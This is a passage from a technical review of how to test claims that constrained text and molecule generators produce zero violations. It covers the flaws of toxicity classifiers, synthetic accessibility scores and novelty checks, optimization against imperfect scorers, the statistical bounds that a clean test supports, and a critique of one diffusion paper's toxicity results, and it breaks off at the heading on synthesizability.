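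The classifier also changed without notice. Researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of 100,000 text openings. About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labeled toxic fell by 49%. Text that broke a limit one year could meet it the next without being changed. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, so an insult after that point did not affect the score.

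### Dialect, implicit hostility and context

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence on dialect. In a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English than if they were not. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect. Part of the error therefore comes from the labels, and more labels of the same kind would not remove it.

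Large language models, which now often do this job, have a similar bias. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 20 messages in both Standard American English and African American English, keeping the content the same. 18 of 19 models labeled the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are no longer the newest.

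For a hard constraint, a checker's most serious errors are the violations it passes. Many of these involve implicit hostility, such as a statement that ties human worth to skin color without using a slur. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. The table shows their results on Civil Comments, a set of mostly explicit comments, and on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written set of implicit ones.

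| Service | Explicit hate missed | Implicit hate missed | Harmless ToxiGen texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 20.9% | 75.4% | 1.2% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% | 63.9% | 16.4% |
| Amazon | 8.1% | 51.9% | 7.2% |
| Google | 1.8% | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% | 33.2% | 5.6% |

Google's service missed little explicit hate, but it also flagged 58% of the harmless texts in that set. OpenAI's figure for implicit hate is probably too low. Half the ToxiGen texts were hateful, so the overall accuracy of 70.3% in the same paper implies that OpenAI's service missed about 54% of the hateful ones. On a set of implicit hate written by people, it missed 53%.

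Prompting a language model to judge the text doesn't solve the problem either. In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), ordinary prompting methods detected 42% to 59% of implicit hate, while a system of several cooperating agents detected 75%.

A checker that misses context can block harmless text and pass harmful text. People quote slurs to criticize them, and some groups use slurs about themselves in a friendly way. A classifier that receives only the text can't tell these uses from an attack. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) examined the automatic moderator on Twitch, a video-streaming site, and found profanity in nearly 73% of the harmless messages that the moderator blocked from one dataset.

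Classifiers also disagree with each other. Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (*Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, 2026) ran four of them on the same model responses and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Most pairs scored below 0.20. Some disagreement is expected, because one classifier detects refusals and another detects compliance with harmful requests. But the two designed to detect toxic or hateful language scored only 0.33 on responses to RealToxicityPrompts and 0.08 on responses to ToxiGen.

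### Comparing scores with human ratings

In 2021, Welbl and colleagues tested whether lower toxicity scores meant less toxic text. They removed documents that Perspective scored as toxic from the training data, then trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on what remained. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. They also filtered outputs with their own classifier. They generated up to four continuations and returned the first with a very low score, or the lowest-scoring one if none was low enough.

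Together, the two measures greatly reduced the automatic toxicity scores. For toxic openings, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 fell from 87% to 8%. Human raters also judged the text less toxic, so the lower scores reflected a real improvement.

However, raters usually found the strongly filtered models' continuations harmless even when Perspective scored them above 0.75. In the strictest version trained on filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". As toxic text becomes rarer, false alarms make up a growing share of high scores even if the classifier stays the same, so pushing the score down further would remove mostly harmless text. Filtering the training data had already made the model worse at predicting text, especially text about minority groups and tweets in African American English.

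Welbl and colleagues deliberately gave their raters more high-scoring texts, so the study is most informative about false alarms. A claim of zero violations depends on the texts that score low, where implicit hostility is most likely to go unnoticed.

People disagree about what is toxic, so human ratings are an imperfect standard. In *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026), three game researchers labeled 100 chat messages. Agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.55 between two researchers and 0.53 between a researcher and a language model. By this measure the model was about as reliable as another person, but the researchers often did not agree on a single label for it to match.

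High average accuracy can also hide a consistent error. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four language models on HateCheck, a public test suite. All four scored above 95% on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts. But on sentences that differed only in the group they named, two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

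The models' explanations suggest a reason for the gap. One model missed the version about women for 30 sentence templates. In 22 of these, its explanation classed that version as personal dislike or as not targeting a group, but classed the same sentence about another group as an attack on a protected group. Adding a definition of hate speech that explicitly covered sex did not close the gap.

### How the synthetic accessibility score works

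The synthetic accessibility score is a formula, so its weaknesses are easier to find. Ertl and Schuffenhauer (2009), in *Estimation of synthetic accessibility score of drug-like molecules based on molecular complexity*, wanted a score fast enough to rank millions of molecules, and they assumed that chemists have often made the structures that are easy to make.

They broke 934,046 known molecules into fragments, each consisting of an atom and its near neighbors. This gave 605,864 kinds of fragment. About half occurred only once, and 3,759 occurred more than 1,000 times. Each kind gets a value based on the logarithm of its count, positive if it is common and negative if it is rare. To score a new molecule, a program

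1. averages the values of its fragments;
2. subtracts a penalty for size, unusual ring systems, rings of more than eight atoms and stereocenters (atoms whose neighbors can have two mirror-image arrangements);
3. rescales the result to run from 1 for easy to 10 for very difficult.

In the RDKit version, the penalty for four stereocenters is log₁₀ 5, or 0.70, which adds about one point to the final score.

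Averaging can hide a fragment that makes a molecule impossible to synthesize. Suppose a molecule has 30 fragments, of which 29 have a value of 1 and one very rare fragment has a value of −4. The average is 0.83. Replacing the rare fragment with a common one would raise the average to 1 and improve the final score by only about 0.2 points.

### How well the score predicts synthesis

Ertl and Schuffenhauer compared the score with the ratings that nine chemists at the drug company Novartis gave 40 molecules on a scale from 1 to 10. The score explained 89% of the variation in the chemists' average rating. It explained 80% for medium-sized molecules, whose size is less useful for predicting the rating. The chemists agreed less well with each other, and for a few molecules some of their ratings differed by six points or more.

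Skoraczyński, Kitlas and colleagues (2023), in *Critical assessment of synthetic accessibility scores in computer-assisted synthesis planning*, compared the score with AiZynthFinder on 49 compounds. AiZynthFinder is a program that works backward from a molecule to ingredients that a laboratory can buy. In pairs where the program found a route for only one compound, the score ranked that compound as easier to make 90% of the time. With the best cutoff, the score correctly predicted whether the program would find a route for 81% of the compounds, while always predicting failure would have been right for 55%. The 81% somewhat overstates the score's accuracy because the researchers chose the cutoff using the same compounds.

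AiZynthFinder is an imperfect standard because it can fail to find a route to a molecule that can be made. Chemists have published ways to make 44 of the 49 compounds, but the program found routes for only 20 of those. Another planner, Retro*, solved five of 18 complex molecules within ten steps, according to *Estimating the synthetic accessibility of molecules with building block and reaction-aware SAScore*.

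Neither comparison involved making molecules in a laboratory. Together they show the score is useful for ranking molecules, but they don't show how many molecules scoring below 4 a chemist could make. That number also changes over time, because new reactions and ingredients make difficult molecules easier to make, and a fixed table of fragment counts cannot reflect them. *Directly optimizing for synthesizability in generative molecular design using retrosynthesis models* describes the score as a measure of complexity that correlates with whether planners find a route.

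### What counts as new

A novelty check needs a rule for when two things are the same.

| Check | Counts as a copy | Accepts as new |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string match | An identical string | The same molecule written differently |
| Canonical match | Any spelling of the same molecule | A known molecule with one extra atom |
| Similarity limit | A molecule that shares most of its fragments with a known one | A variant just beyond the limit |
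| n-gram overlap | A text that shares any run of n words with a known one | A copy with a word changed in every run |

Chemists often write molecules as SMILES strings, and one molecule can have many. Ethanol can be written as CCO, OCC or C(O)C. If a database contains only CCO, an exact string match treats the other two as new. A canonical match avoids this by first converting each molecule's strings to one standard spelling, using a toolkit such as RDKit.

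Canonical matching still counts a molecule as novel if it differs only slightly from one in the training data. In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (2019), Renz and colleagues showed this with a deliberately useless generator called AddCarbon. It takes a molecule from the training data, inserts a carbon atom at a random place, and returns the result if it is valid and not in the training data. Ethanol, for example, could become propanol (CCCO). AddCarbon scored almost perfectly for validity and novelty on a standard benchmark. It also did well on measures of similarity to the training data, because its outputs are near-copies of molecules in it.

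Cardei and colleagues' novelty search creates similar pressure, because it makes the cheapest change that produces an unseen sequence.

A similarity limit can exclude such near-copies. The usual measure, Tanimoto similarity, divides the number of fragments two molecules share by the number of distinct fragments found in either. If one molecule has 40 fragments, the other has 44, and they share 36, the similarity is 36/48, or 0.75. Somebody has to choose the limit, and a strict one will reject some useful molecules, because adding a single carbon atom can greatly change how a drug behaves in the body.

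The equivalent problem for text is copying with small edits. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito and colleagues blocked every token that would complete a run of n tokens from the training data. This prevented verbatim copying of that length, but the model still produced copies with small differences in wording or formatting. With n = 10, a copy can pass the filter if every tenth token is changed, which leaves 90% of the text intact. A much smaller n would block ordinary phrases such as "at the end of the".

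*CopyBench* (2024), by Chen and colleagues, also measured the copying of characters and events from novels. Methods applied during generation mainly reduced word-for-word copying and did little to reduce the copying of plots and characters, which an n-gram check cannot detect.

### Why optimization finds a checker's errors

When a checker misses some violations, filtering the base model's samples lets them through only as often as the model happens to produce them. A method that searches for the best score can make them much more common.

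Suppose 60% of a model's outputs are acceptable and 39% are violations that the checker rejects. The remaining 1% are violations to which the checker mistakenly gives the best score. Rejection sampling returns the first output that passes, while best-of-n returns the best-scoring of n outputs.

| Method | Violations among returned outputs |
|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 1.6% |
| Best of 10 | 9.6% |
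| Best of 100 | 63% |
| Best of 500 | 99% |

The checker is the same in every row. Best-of-n does worse because one violating candidate with a mistaken top score is enough for it to return a violation. If the missed violations received ordinary passing scores, the effect would be much weaker.

Following the surrogate's gradients can lead to outputs that it misjudges and that the base model would almost never produce by chance. The gradients point to the changes that lower the score fastest, whether or not those changes make the text less toxic. In the discrete diffusion method from the previous section, the surrogate also scores blends of tokens instead of real text, so its accuracy on ordinary comments is weak evidence of its accuracy on these blends.

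Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, the change in the large model's score followed

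R(d) = d · (α − β · d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, all the improvement is gone, although the score being optimized is higher than ever. Larger imitation models, trained on more data, made the problem less severe but did not remove it.

In a similar test, Renz and colleagues optimized molecules against a classifier that predicted biological activity, then scored them with control classifiers. One control was trained on the same data with a different random seed, and another was trained on different data for the same task. The optimized score rose well above the control scores.

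In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (2022), Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto dispute the explanation. They found that the classifiers disagreed about existing molecules even before any optimization. With better classifiers, the optimized molecules also scored well on the control classifiers. A gap between the scores therefore does not prove that the search exploited errors. In both studies, though, the researchers needed a separate classifier to find out whether the high scores could be trusted.

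In two 2026 examples from the section on retraining, a score improved but the property it stands for did not. One was GrammarRL trained on a single reward, and the other was Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning.

### Why the enforcing scorer cannot confirm its own success

Suppose a program revises each text until a classifier scores it below 0.25, then reports that the same classifier found no violations. The result would be the same however accurate the classifier was. It shows that the program reached its stopping condition for every text, which is worth knowing if the search could have failed, but it is not evidence that readers would find the texts acceptable.

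The same problem can arise when two programs share a source. Skoraczyński and colleagues also tested RAscore, a synthesizability score trained on AiZynthFinder's results. RAscore predicted AiZynthFinder's success well, but they conclude that this does not necessarily make it a good measure of synthesizability in general. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* describes a larger loop in toxicity research. Researchers used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data, label examples for training other classifiers, and grade the resulting models. A model that had learned Perspective's mistakes could then score well because of them.

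Welbl and colleagues sensibly filtered outputs with one classifier and scored them with another, but the two were not fully independent because both were trained on people's toxicity labels for online comments. Detoxify, an open-source alternative to Perspective, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released and uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

A different language model is not fully independent either. In Wang and Song's test, all four models erred on the same text 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. Many of these shared errors arose because the models and the benchmark differed on whether abuse of an individual counts as hate speech, so not all were plain mistakes. But if several judges share a definition that isn't the intended one, their agreement does not show that a text meets the intended definition.

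The best evidence comes from people who rate a sample of the texts that passed, without knowing which method produced them. Checking only the flagged texts would not reveal what the checker missed. For synthesizability, the equivalent is to have chemists try to make some of the molecules that passed.

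## What zero observed violations prove statistically

Even with a perfect checker, a test covers only some of the outputs a generator can produce. If none of 1,000 samples breaks the constraint, the true violation rate may be zero, or it may be too low to show up in a test of that size. The standard formula for error bars wrongly suggests certainty here, because its interval shrinks to zero width when every result is the same (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*).

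### The bound after a clean test

Suppose each output independently violates the constraint with probability v. All n samples are then clean with probability (1 − v)ⁿ. This falls as v rises, and it reaches 5% at

v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a test of n independent samples finds no violations, the 95% upper bound on the true violation rate is the value v that solves (1 − v)^n = 0.05. If the true rate were higher than v, a test with no violations would happen less than 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − v) is close to −v when v is small, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

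| Clean samples | 95% upper bound | Violations this allows in a million outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 7.4% | 74,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The first row roughly matches the number of extremism prompts in OpenAI's test of its newer image models, described in the section on filtering. OpenAI reported zero violations in that category, which is consistent with a violation rate of up to 7.4%.

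Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 clean samples. Smaller tests often find no violations even when the system is unsafe. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, a test with 520 prompts finds no harmful outputs 59% of the time.

Some papers, such as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), report a two-sided interval, which uses 0.025 in place of 0.05. This raises the bound for 1,000 samples from 0.30% to 0.37%.

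Comparing two methods takes more data than bounding one. Suppose method A has no violations in 200 samples and method B has two. If the methods have the same true rate, two violations will both come from B about one time in four. Kaur estimates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%.

### Violations the checker misses

A checker's sensitivity is the share of true violations it detects. With sensitivity s, the checker detects violations at a rate of s · v, so we divide the bound by s to get a bound on v. For 1,000 clean samples, a sensitivity of 0.8 raises the bound from 0.30% to 0.37%. At a sensitivity of 0.25, about what Perspective achieved on implicit hate in the previous section, the bound is 1.2%.

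Sensitivity must also be estimated. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates it from human-labeled examples and gives intervals that include the uncertainty from both those examples and the test. Suppose a checker caught 40 of 50 known violations. The 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is about 0.68, which raises the upper bound on the violation rate to 0.44%. This result combines two bounds that could each be wrong 5% of the time, so it holds with at least 90% confidence.

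The known violations also have to resemble the ones the system still produces. If the sampler searched for outputs that this checker accepts, or a filter discarded outputs that the checker rejected, then the checker's sensitivity to the remaining violations is zero. A test that finds no violations is then consistent with any true rate from 0 to 100%.

### Several samples from one prompt

Testers often draw several outputs per prompt. If one answer to a prompt is acceptable, the others probably are too, so ten answers to one prompt carry less information than one answer to each of ten prompts. The usual correction divides the number of samples by the design effect,

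1 + (m − 1) · ρ,

where m is the number of samples per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. With 100 prompts, ten samples each and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 1,000 samples then count as about 182, and the bound rises to 1.6%.

Kaur warns that putting this reduced number into the exact formula is only a rule of thumb, and recommends a model that gives each prompt its own violation rate. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives a bound of 1.0% for this example. If all ten answers to a prompt always passed or failed together, the test would have only 100 independent samples and the bound would be 3.0%.

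A test with no violations can't show how correlated answers to the same prompt are, because the results don't vary. Testers can estimate this correlation from the base model's violations on the same prompts, though the constraint may change it. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, the correlation was 0.258 with 20 answers per prompt, so the 2,400 answers provided only as much information as 407 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for related questions, but these are also zero when there are no violations.

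### Denominators

The numerator and denominator have to count the same thing. Kaur found a mismatch in the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic drew five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four harmful cases. If these are four prompts, the 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But users receive responses, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 drawn. The observed rate per response was 0.24% if one response in each case was harmful, and 1.2% if all five were.

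Dropped outputs cause a similar problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attempts time out and the tester excludes them. The remaining 950 clean outputs give an upper bound of 0.32%. That bound is right if the real system also returns nothing after a time-out, though the report should still mention that 5% of requests got no answer. If the real system instead returns its unfinished draft, all 50 might be violations, which would make the observed rate 5% and the upper bound 6.3%. The same choice arises for refusals and for strings that the checker cannot parse.

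### Settings chosen after seeing the results

Suppose a team tests 20 settings with 200 samples each and reports a setting that had no violations. A setting with a true violation rate of 2% has a 1.8% chance of producing no violations in 200 samples. If all 20 settings have that rate, there is a 30% chance that at least one produces no violations, and the team will then report an upper bound of 1.5%, which is below the true rate.

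The simplest remedy is to pick a setting and test it again on new samples. The team could also divide the 5% allowance by 20, which doubles the bound to 3.0%. Deciding beforehand what would count as success also helps. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests a procedure for evaluating AI systems, set its tolerance for false alarms at 20% in advance. It found no false alarms among 20 components and reported an upper limit of 13.9%.

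### Prompts in the test and in use

The bound applies only to prompts from the same source as the test prompts. Suppose a model never violates its constraint on ordinary prompts but does on 30% of deliberate attacks. If 1% of its users' prompts are attacks, its overall violation rate is 0.3%, but a test made only of ordinary prompts will produce no violations.

A tester who knows that no prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the test can multiply the test's bound by ten to get a bound on the violation rate in use. Kaur notes that without such an assumption, a test with no violations places no limit on that rate. Kaur also compared two widely used sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On a similarity scale, the requests scored 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the real queries, so the requests do not represent ordinary use, though they may still resemble real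 attacks.

Small changes in a request's wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model paraphrase harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. In one case, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

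Drawing one answer per prompt can also hide risk. When Angell and colleagues took only Llama-3.1-8B's most predictable answer to each of 313 requests, the answer was harmful for 1.6% of them. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

### Proof by construction

A proof can establish a violation rate of exactly zero, which no number of samples can do. Token masking with an exact checker has such a proof, and it can also take much less work than filtering. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) gives an example in which each symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the string of all zeros is valid. For 20 symbols, drawing and checking one symbol at a time takes 40 checks on average, while filtering finished strings takes about a million draws.

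The proof covers the algorithm, but the software may still have bugs. Random samples are a poor way to find them, because a bug may affect only an unusual feature that typical outputs never use. Testing with deliberately invalid examples, as Geng and colleagues did on JSON engines, reveals more bugs. Developers can also run a separately written checker on every output. If the checker rejects an output, at least one of the two programs has a bug.

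Rigoni, İşlek and Navarin's ring-limited generator produced 50,000 molecules with no violations, which alone would give an upper bound of 0.006% on its violation rate. The method already guarantees zero violations, so the molecules mainly test the code.

### Conformal risk control

Nobody can prove that people will find a text acceptable. For constraints like this, conformal risk control uses labeled examples to set a filter's strictness λ, and guarantees an average failure rate. *CARE* (2026), which applies the method to medical summaries, states the theorem. Each example i has a loss Lᵢ(λ) between 0 and 1, which must never rise as the filter becomes stricter. The program chooses the smallest λ for which

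(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next example is then at most α.

Suppose people have labeled 999 outputs, the loss is 1 whenever the filter releases a violation, and α is 1%. The program picks the least strict setting that releases at most nine violations. The next output then has at most a 1% chance of being a violation that the filter releases.

Even if the filter releases no violations, the left side is still 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 9,999 labeled examples. This is about a third of the 30,000 needed earlier because the guarantee is weaker. It holds only on average over all the example sets the team might have drawn, so a particular filter can exceed the limit. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) distinguishes this average guarantee from a high-confidence bound on the filter in use.

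The theorem also requires the labeled examples and the next one to be exchangeable, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same in any order. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card affects which ones remain. Exchangeability generally fails for prompts from a new group of users, outputs from an updated model, and prompts from attackers who have studied the filter.

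Retries can break the rule about losses because they can make the loss for an example rise as the filter gets stricter. A stricter filter may reject a harmless first draft and then miss a violation in the second.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tests how well such guarantees hold for models that make automated decisions. In 147 of its 190 evaluations with exchangeable data, the usual way of choosing a threshold, which offers no guarantee, missed its target too often. Its average failure rates were 29% to 48%, against a limit of 5%. A more cautious rule lowered the averages to between 1.5% and 2.7%, but allowed 51 to 165 fewer automated decisions per 1,000. On new items, one model missed a 99% target in 30% of trials, even with a method that guarantees its results for exchangeable data.

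A guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. *SAFER* (2025) samples several answers to a question and then filters them. Its observed error rates stayed below its limits, but in one set of tests those limits ranged from 52.5% to 70%.

### Bounding the probability of forbidden texts

For an autoregressive model, a program can sometimes bound the violation rate for a single prompt without any statistical uncertainty. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explores the tree of possible replies, always extending the most probable unfinished text. The model gives the exact probability of each reply, and a checker tests whether the reply passes. If the program has found acceptable replies with a total probability of 70% and violations totaling 12%, the other 18% is unresolved, so the true violation rate is between 12% and 30%.

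Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models on 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, with replies of at most 32 tokens. They called a prompt safe if the model had at least a 90% chance of giving a reply that the Detoxify classifier accepted.

| Model | Proved safe | Proved risky | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 142 | 54 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B | 74 | 93 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 279 | 20 |

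Each prompt took about two minutes. Even a "safe" prompt may produce a violation up to 10% of the time, so these certificates fall far short of guaranteeing zero violations. They also depend on Detoxify's classifications and on the length limit, and they apply only to sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities. Longer replies have far more possible continuations, so more of the probability would stay unresolved.

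Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree but compute only a lower bound on the violation rate. In one test on Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies and gave an upper limit of 4.9% on the rate. With the same number of generated tokens, the search proved that the model would produce a harmful reply with a probability of at least 6 in 10 million, so the true rate was not zero.

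### Estimating rare violations

Importance sampling estimates a rare probability by drawing from a different model that fails more often. Angell and colleagues create one by shifting the original model's internal activations toward harmful answers. If p(x) is the probability of a text under the original model and q(x) its probability under the altered one, the estimate is the average of

h(x) · p(x) / q(x),

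where h(x) is 1 for a harmful text and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of the altered model's texts are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimate is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities of about this size with 500 samples, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. But if the altered model almost never writes some kinds of violation that the original can produce, the estimate will usually be too low. The method also needs each text's probability under both models, which is easy to compute for a token mask but usually not for a diffusion model with projection steps.

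Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that a sample average of zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. They tested ways to estimate the probability that an input would make a small language model choose a particular next token. The true probabilities were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimator could run the model about 65,000 times, while finding the true values took about 4 billion runs.

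*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) added a method that splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. If six stages each have a 1 in 10 chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, the rare event has a probability of 1 in a million. On the same test, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events, and another earlier method tended to overestimate them. The new method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. None of these estimates is an upper bound, and an estimate of zero may only mean that the search failed to find the event.

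### What a report should state

Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading AI models and found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the documents gave the correlation between samples. A claim of zero violations needs at least the following information.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Checker | Its name, version and threshold, its sensitivity on similar outputs, and whether it also guided the sampling |
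| Denominator | How many attempts there were, and how many the tester excluded as invalid, refused or timed out |
| Sample size and interval | The number of prompts, the samples per prompt, and a 95% upper bound that allows for correlation |
| Prompt source | Where the prompts came from, how they differ from those in use, and whether anyone used them to choose settings |
| Fallback behavior | What the user receives when enforcement fails, and how often that happens |
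| Solver tolerance | How large a violation the program treats as zero, and how often it reached its iteration limit |
| Independent re-score | The violation rate according to people or a checker that played no part in enforcement |

Tolerance matters even for a simple threshold. If the toxicity limit is 0.25 and the solver accepts errors up to 0.001, it may return a text that scores 0.2504, which a strict checker would reject.

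Running the same language model several times does not count as an independent re-score. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by one model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. The bound from a re-score also depends on how many outputs are re-scored. If a classifier finds no violations in 10,000 outputs and people then read 300 of them and find none, the bound based on human judgment is 1.0%, not the 0.03% based on the classifier.

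## A published zero-violation claim examined: toxicity, synthesizability and novelty

The abstract of Cardei and colleagues' paper on Constrained Discrete Diffusion (CDD) reports "zero constraint violations" across a range of tasks "while preserving fluency, novelty, and coherence". CDD corrects the draft after each denoising step (see the section on discrete diffusion). The table shows violation rates in five tests, using the strictest limit where a test had several.

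| Test | What steered CDD | What scored the output | Base diffusion model | CDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity at most 0.25 | GPT-Neo classifier | Apparently the same classifier | 32.1% | 0% |
| Synthetic accessibility at most 3.0 | GPT-2 model imitating RDKit | RDKit | 89.4% | 0% |
| Molecule not in the database | Search against the database | The same database | 61.5% | 0% |
| Correct letter count | Program that counts letters | The correct count | 54.5% | 0% |
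| Required word in the right position | Program that places the word | The word's position | 97.5% | 0% |

How much each zero shows depends mainly on whether the same program steered the sampling and scored the result.

### Toxicity

The models generated 1,000 continuations, each 100 tokens long, of openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The researchers chose coherent openings with a toxicity score above 0.5, which tend to provoke toxic text. They ran CDD separately with limits of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75.

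| Share of texts above the limit | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 33.2% | 21.6% | 13.1% |
| GPT-2 with FUDGE, strongest setting | 30.6% | 19.6% | 11.4% |
| Base diffusion model | 32.1% | 23.2% | 17.2% |
| CDD | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PPLM, which steers GPT-2 with a small classifier, was the best baseline, with 16.1% of texts above 0.25. An earlier version of the paper, *Constrained Language Generation with Discrete Diffusion Models* (Cardei, Christopher and colleagues, 2025), reports 15.2% for PPLM and the same zeros for CDD.

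It matters a great deal which classifier produced these scores. Cardei and colleagues describe only one for judging toxicity, a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model that they fine-tuned on Jigsaw's labeled comments. They use it as CDD's surrogate, and they describe the test as meeting a threshold "based on a surrogate model". They also mention "an external evaluator", which could mean a second classifier, but they never name one. In the synthesizability experiment, by contrast, they say explicitly that a separate program did the scoring. GPT-Neo most likely both steered generation in the toxicity experiment and scored the results.

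If so, the zero shows that the correction loop worked, which was not guaranteed because the program gives up after 1,000 rounds. With 1,000 independent texts, the 95% upper bound on the share that GPT-Neo would reject is 0.30%. But the test gives no bound on the share that readers would find toxic, because GPT-Neo accepted any toxic texts that remain.

The comparison with the baselines is also uneven, because CDD could keep revising a text until it passed the GPT-Neo classifier that scored the results, while PPLM and FUDGE used their own classifiers, trained on the same Jigsaw comments. PPLM's drop from about 33% to 16% is therefore better evidence of a real reduction in toxicity, at least in one respect, because PPLM had not optimized against the classifier that measured it. Filtering any baseline's output with GPT-Neo would also have brought its violations to zero, but the experiment doesn't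 include that comparison.

FUDGE was a weak baseline here. Cardei and colleagues tried nine guidance strengths, and its violation rate at the 0.25 limit stayed between 30.6% and 33.5%, close to that of GPT-2 without steering, while its text became much less fluent. Its predictor may have learned the wrong thing, since it barely changed the violation rate at any strength.

The zero-violation result held across different settings. The researchers tried 36 combinations of step size, starting penalty and number of gradient steps on the same 200 prompts, and every text met the limit. This also held when the program checked the constraint less often or started checking later in the denoising process. These runs produced more than 7,200 texts, but because they reused 200 prompts, they amount to far fewer independent samples.

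### Perplexity and coherence

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A score of 50 corresponds to the average uncertainty of choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Cardei and colleagues used a larger GPT-2 model to score the text. With a toxicity limit of 0.25, average perplexity rose from 46.7 for the base diffusion model to 61.6 for CDD.

This average probably understates the change in the texts that CDD corrected. About 68% of the base model's texts already met the limit. If CDD left those alone, the perplexity of the other 32% must have risen by about 46 points on average. The increase is also uneven. In the earlier version of the paper, CDD's average perplexity was 73.7 but its median was 47.6, so a few texts with very high perplexity pulled the average up.

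The test of 36 settings shows the same pattern. Average perplexity ranged from 54 to 126, while the median stayed between 42 and 48. The researchers used the setting with the lowest average in the main experiment, where its average rose from 54 to 61.6. Some worsening is normal when people choose a setting for its good score on a small sample.

Gemma 3, a larger language model, scored each text's coherence from 0 to 100. CDD's averages ranged from 18.6 to 20.6 across the 36 settings, and FUDGE's from 38.8 to 41.8 across its nine. The gap between the two methods is weak evidence of how much the constraint reduces coherence, because FUDGE steers GPT-2, and the diffusion model's perplexity was more than twice GPT-2's before any correction. CDD's low scores also limit what the claim of preserved coherence means, because a text that scores 20 out of 100 has little coherence to preserve.

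The two measures also rank the settings differently. The setting with the lowest perplexity had the lowest coherence score, 18.6, while the setting with an average perplexity of 126 scored 19.2. Gemma may not distinguish well between texts that are all poor.

### Synthesizability

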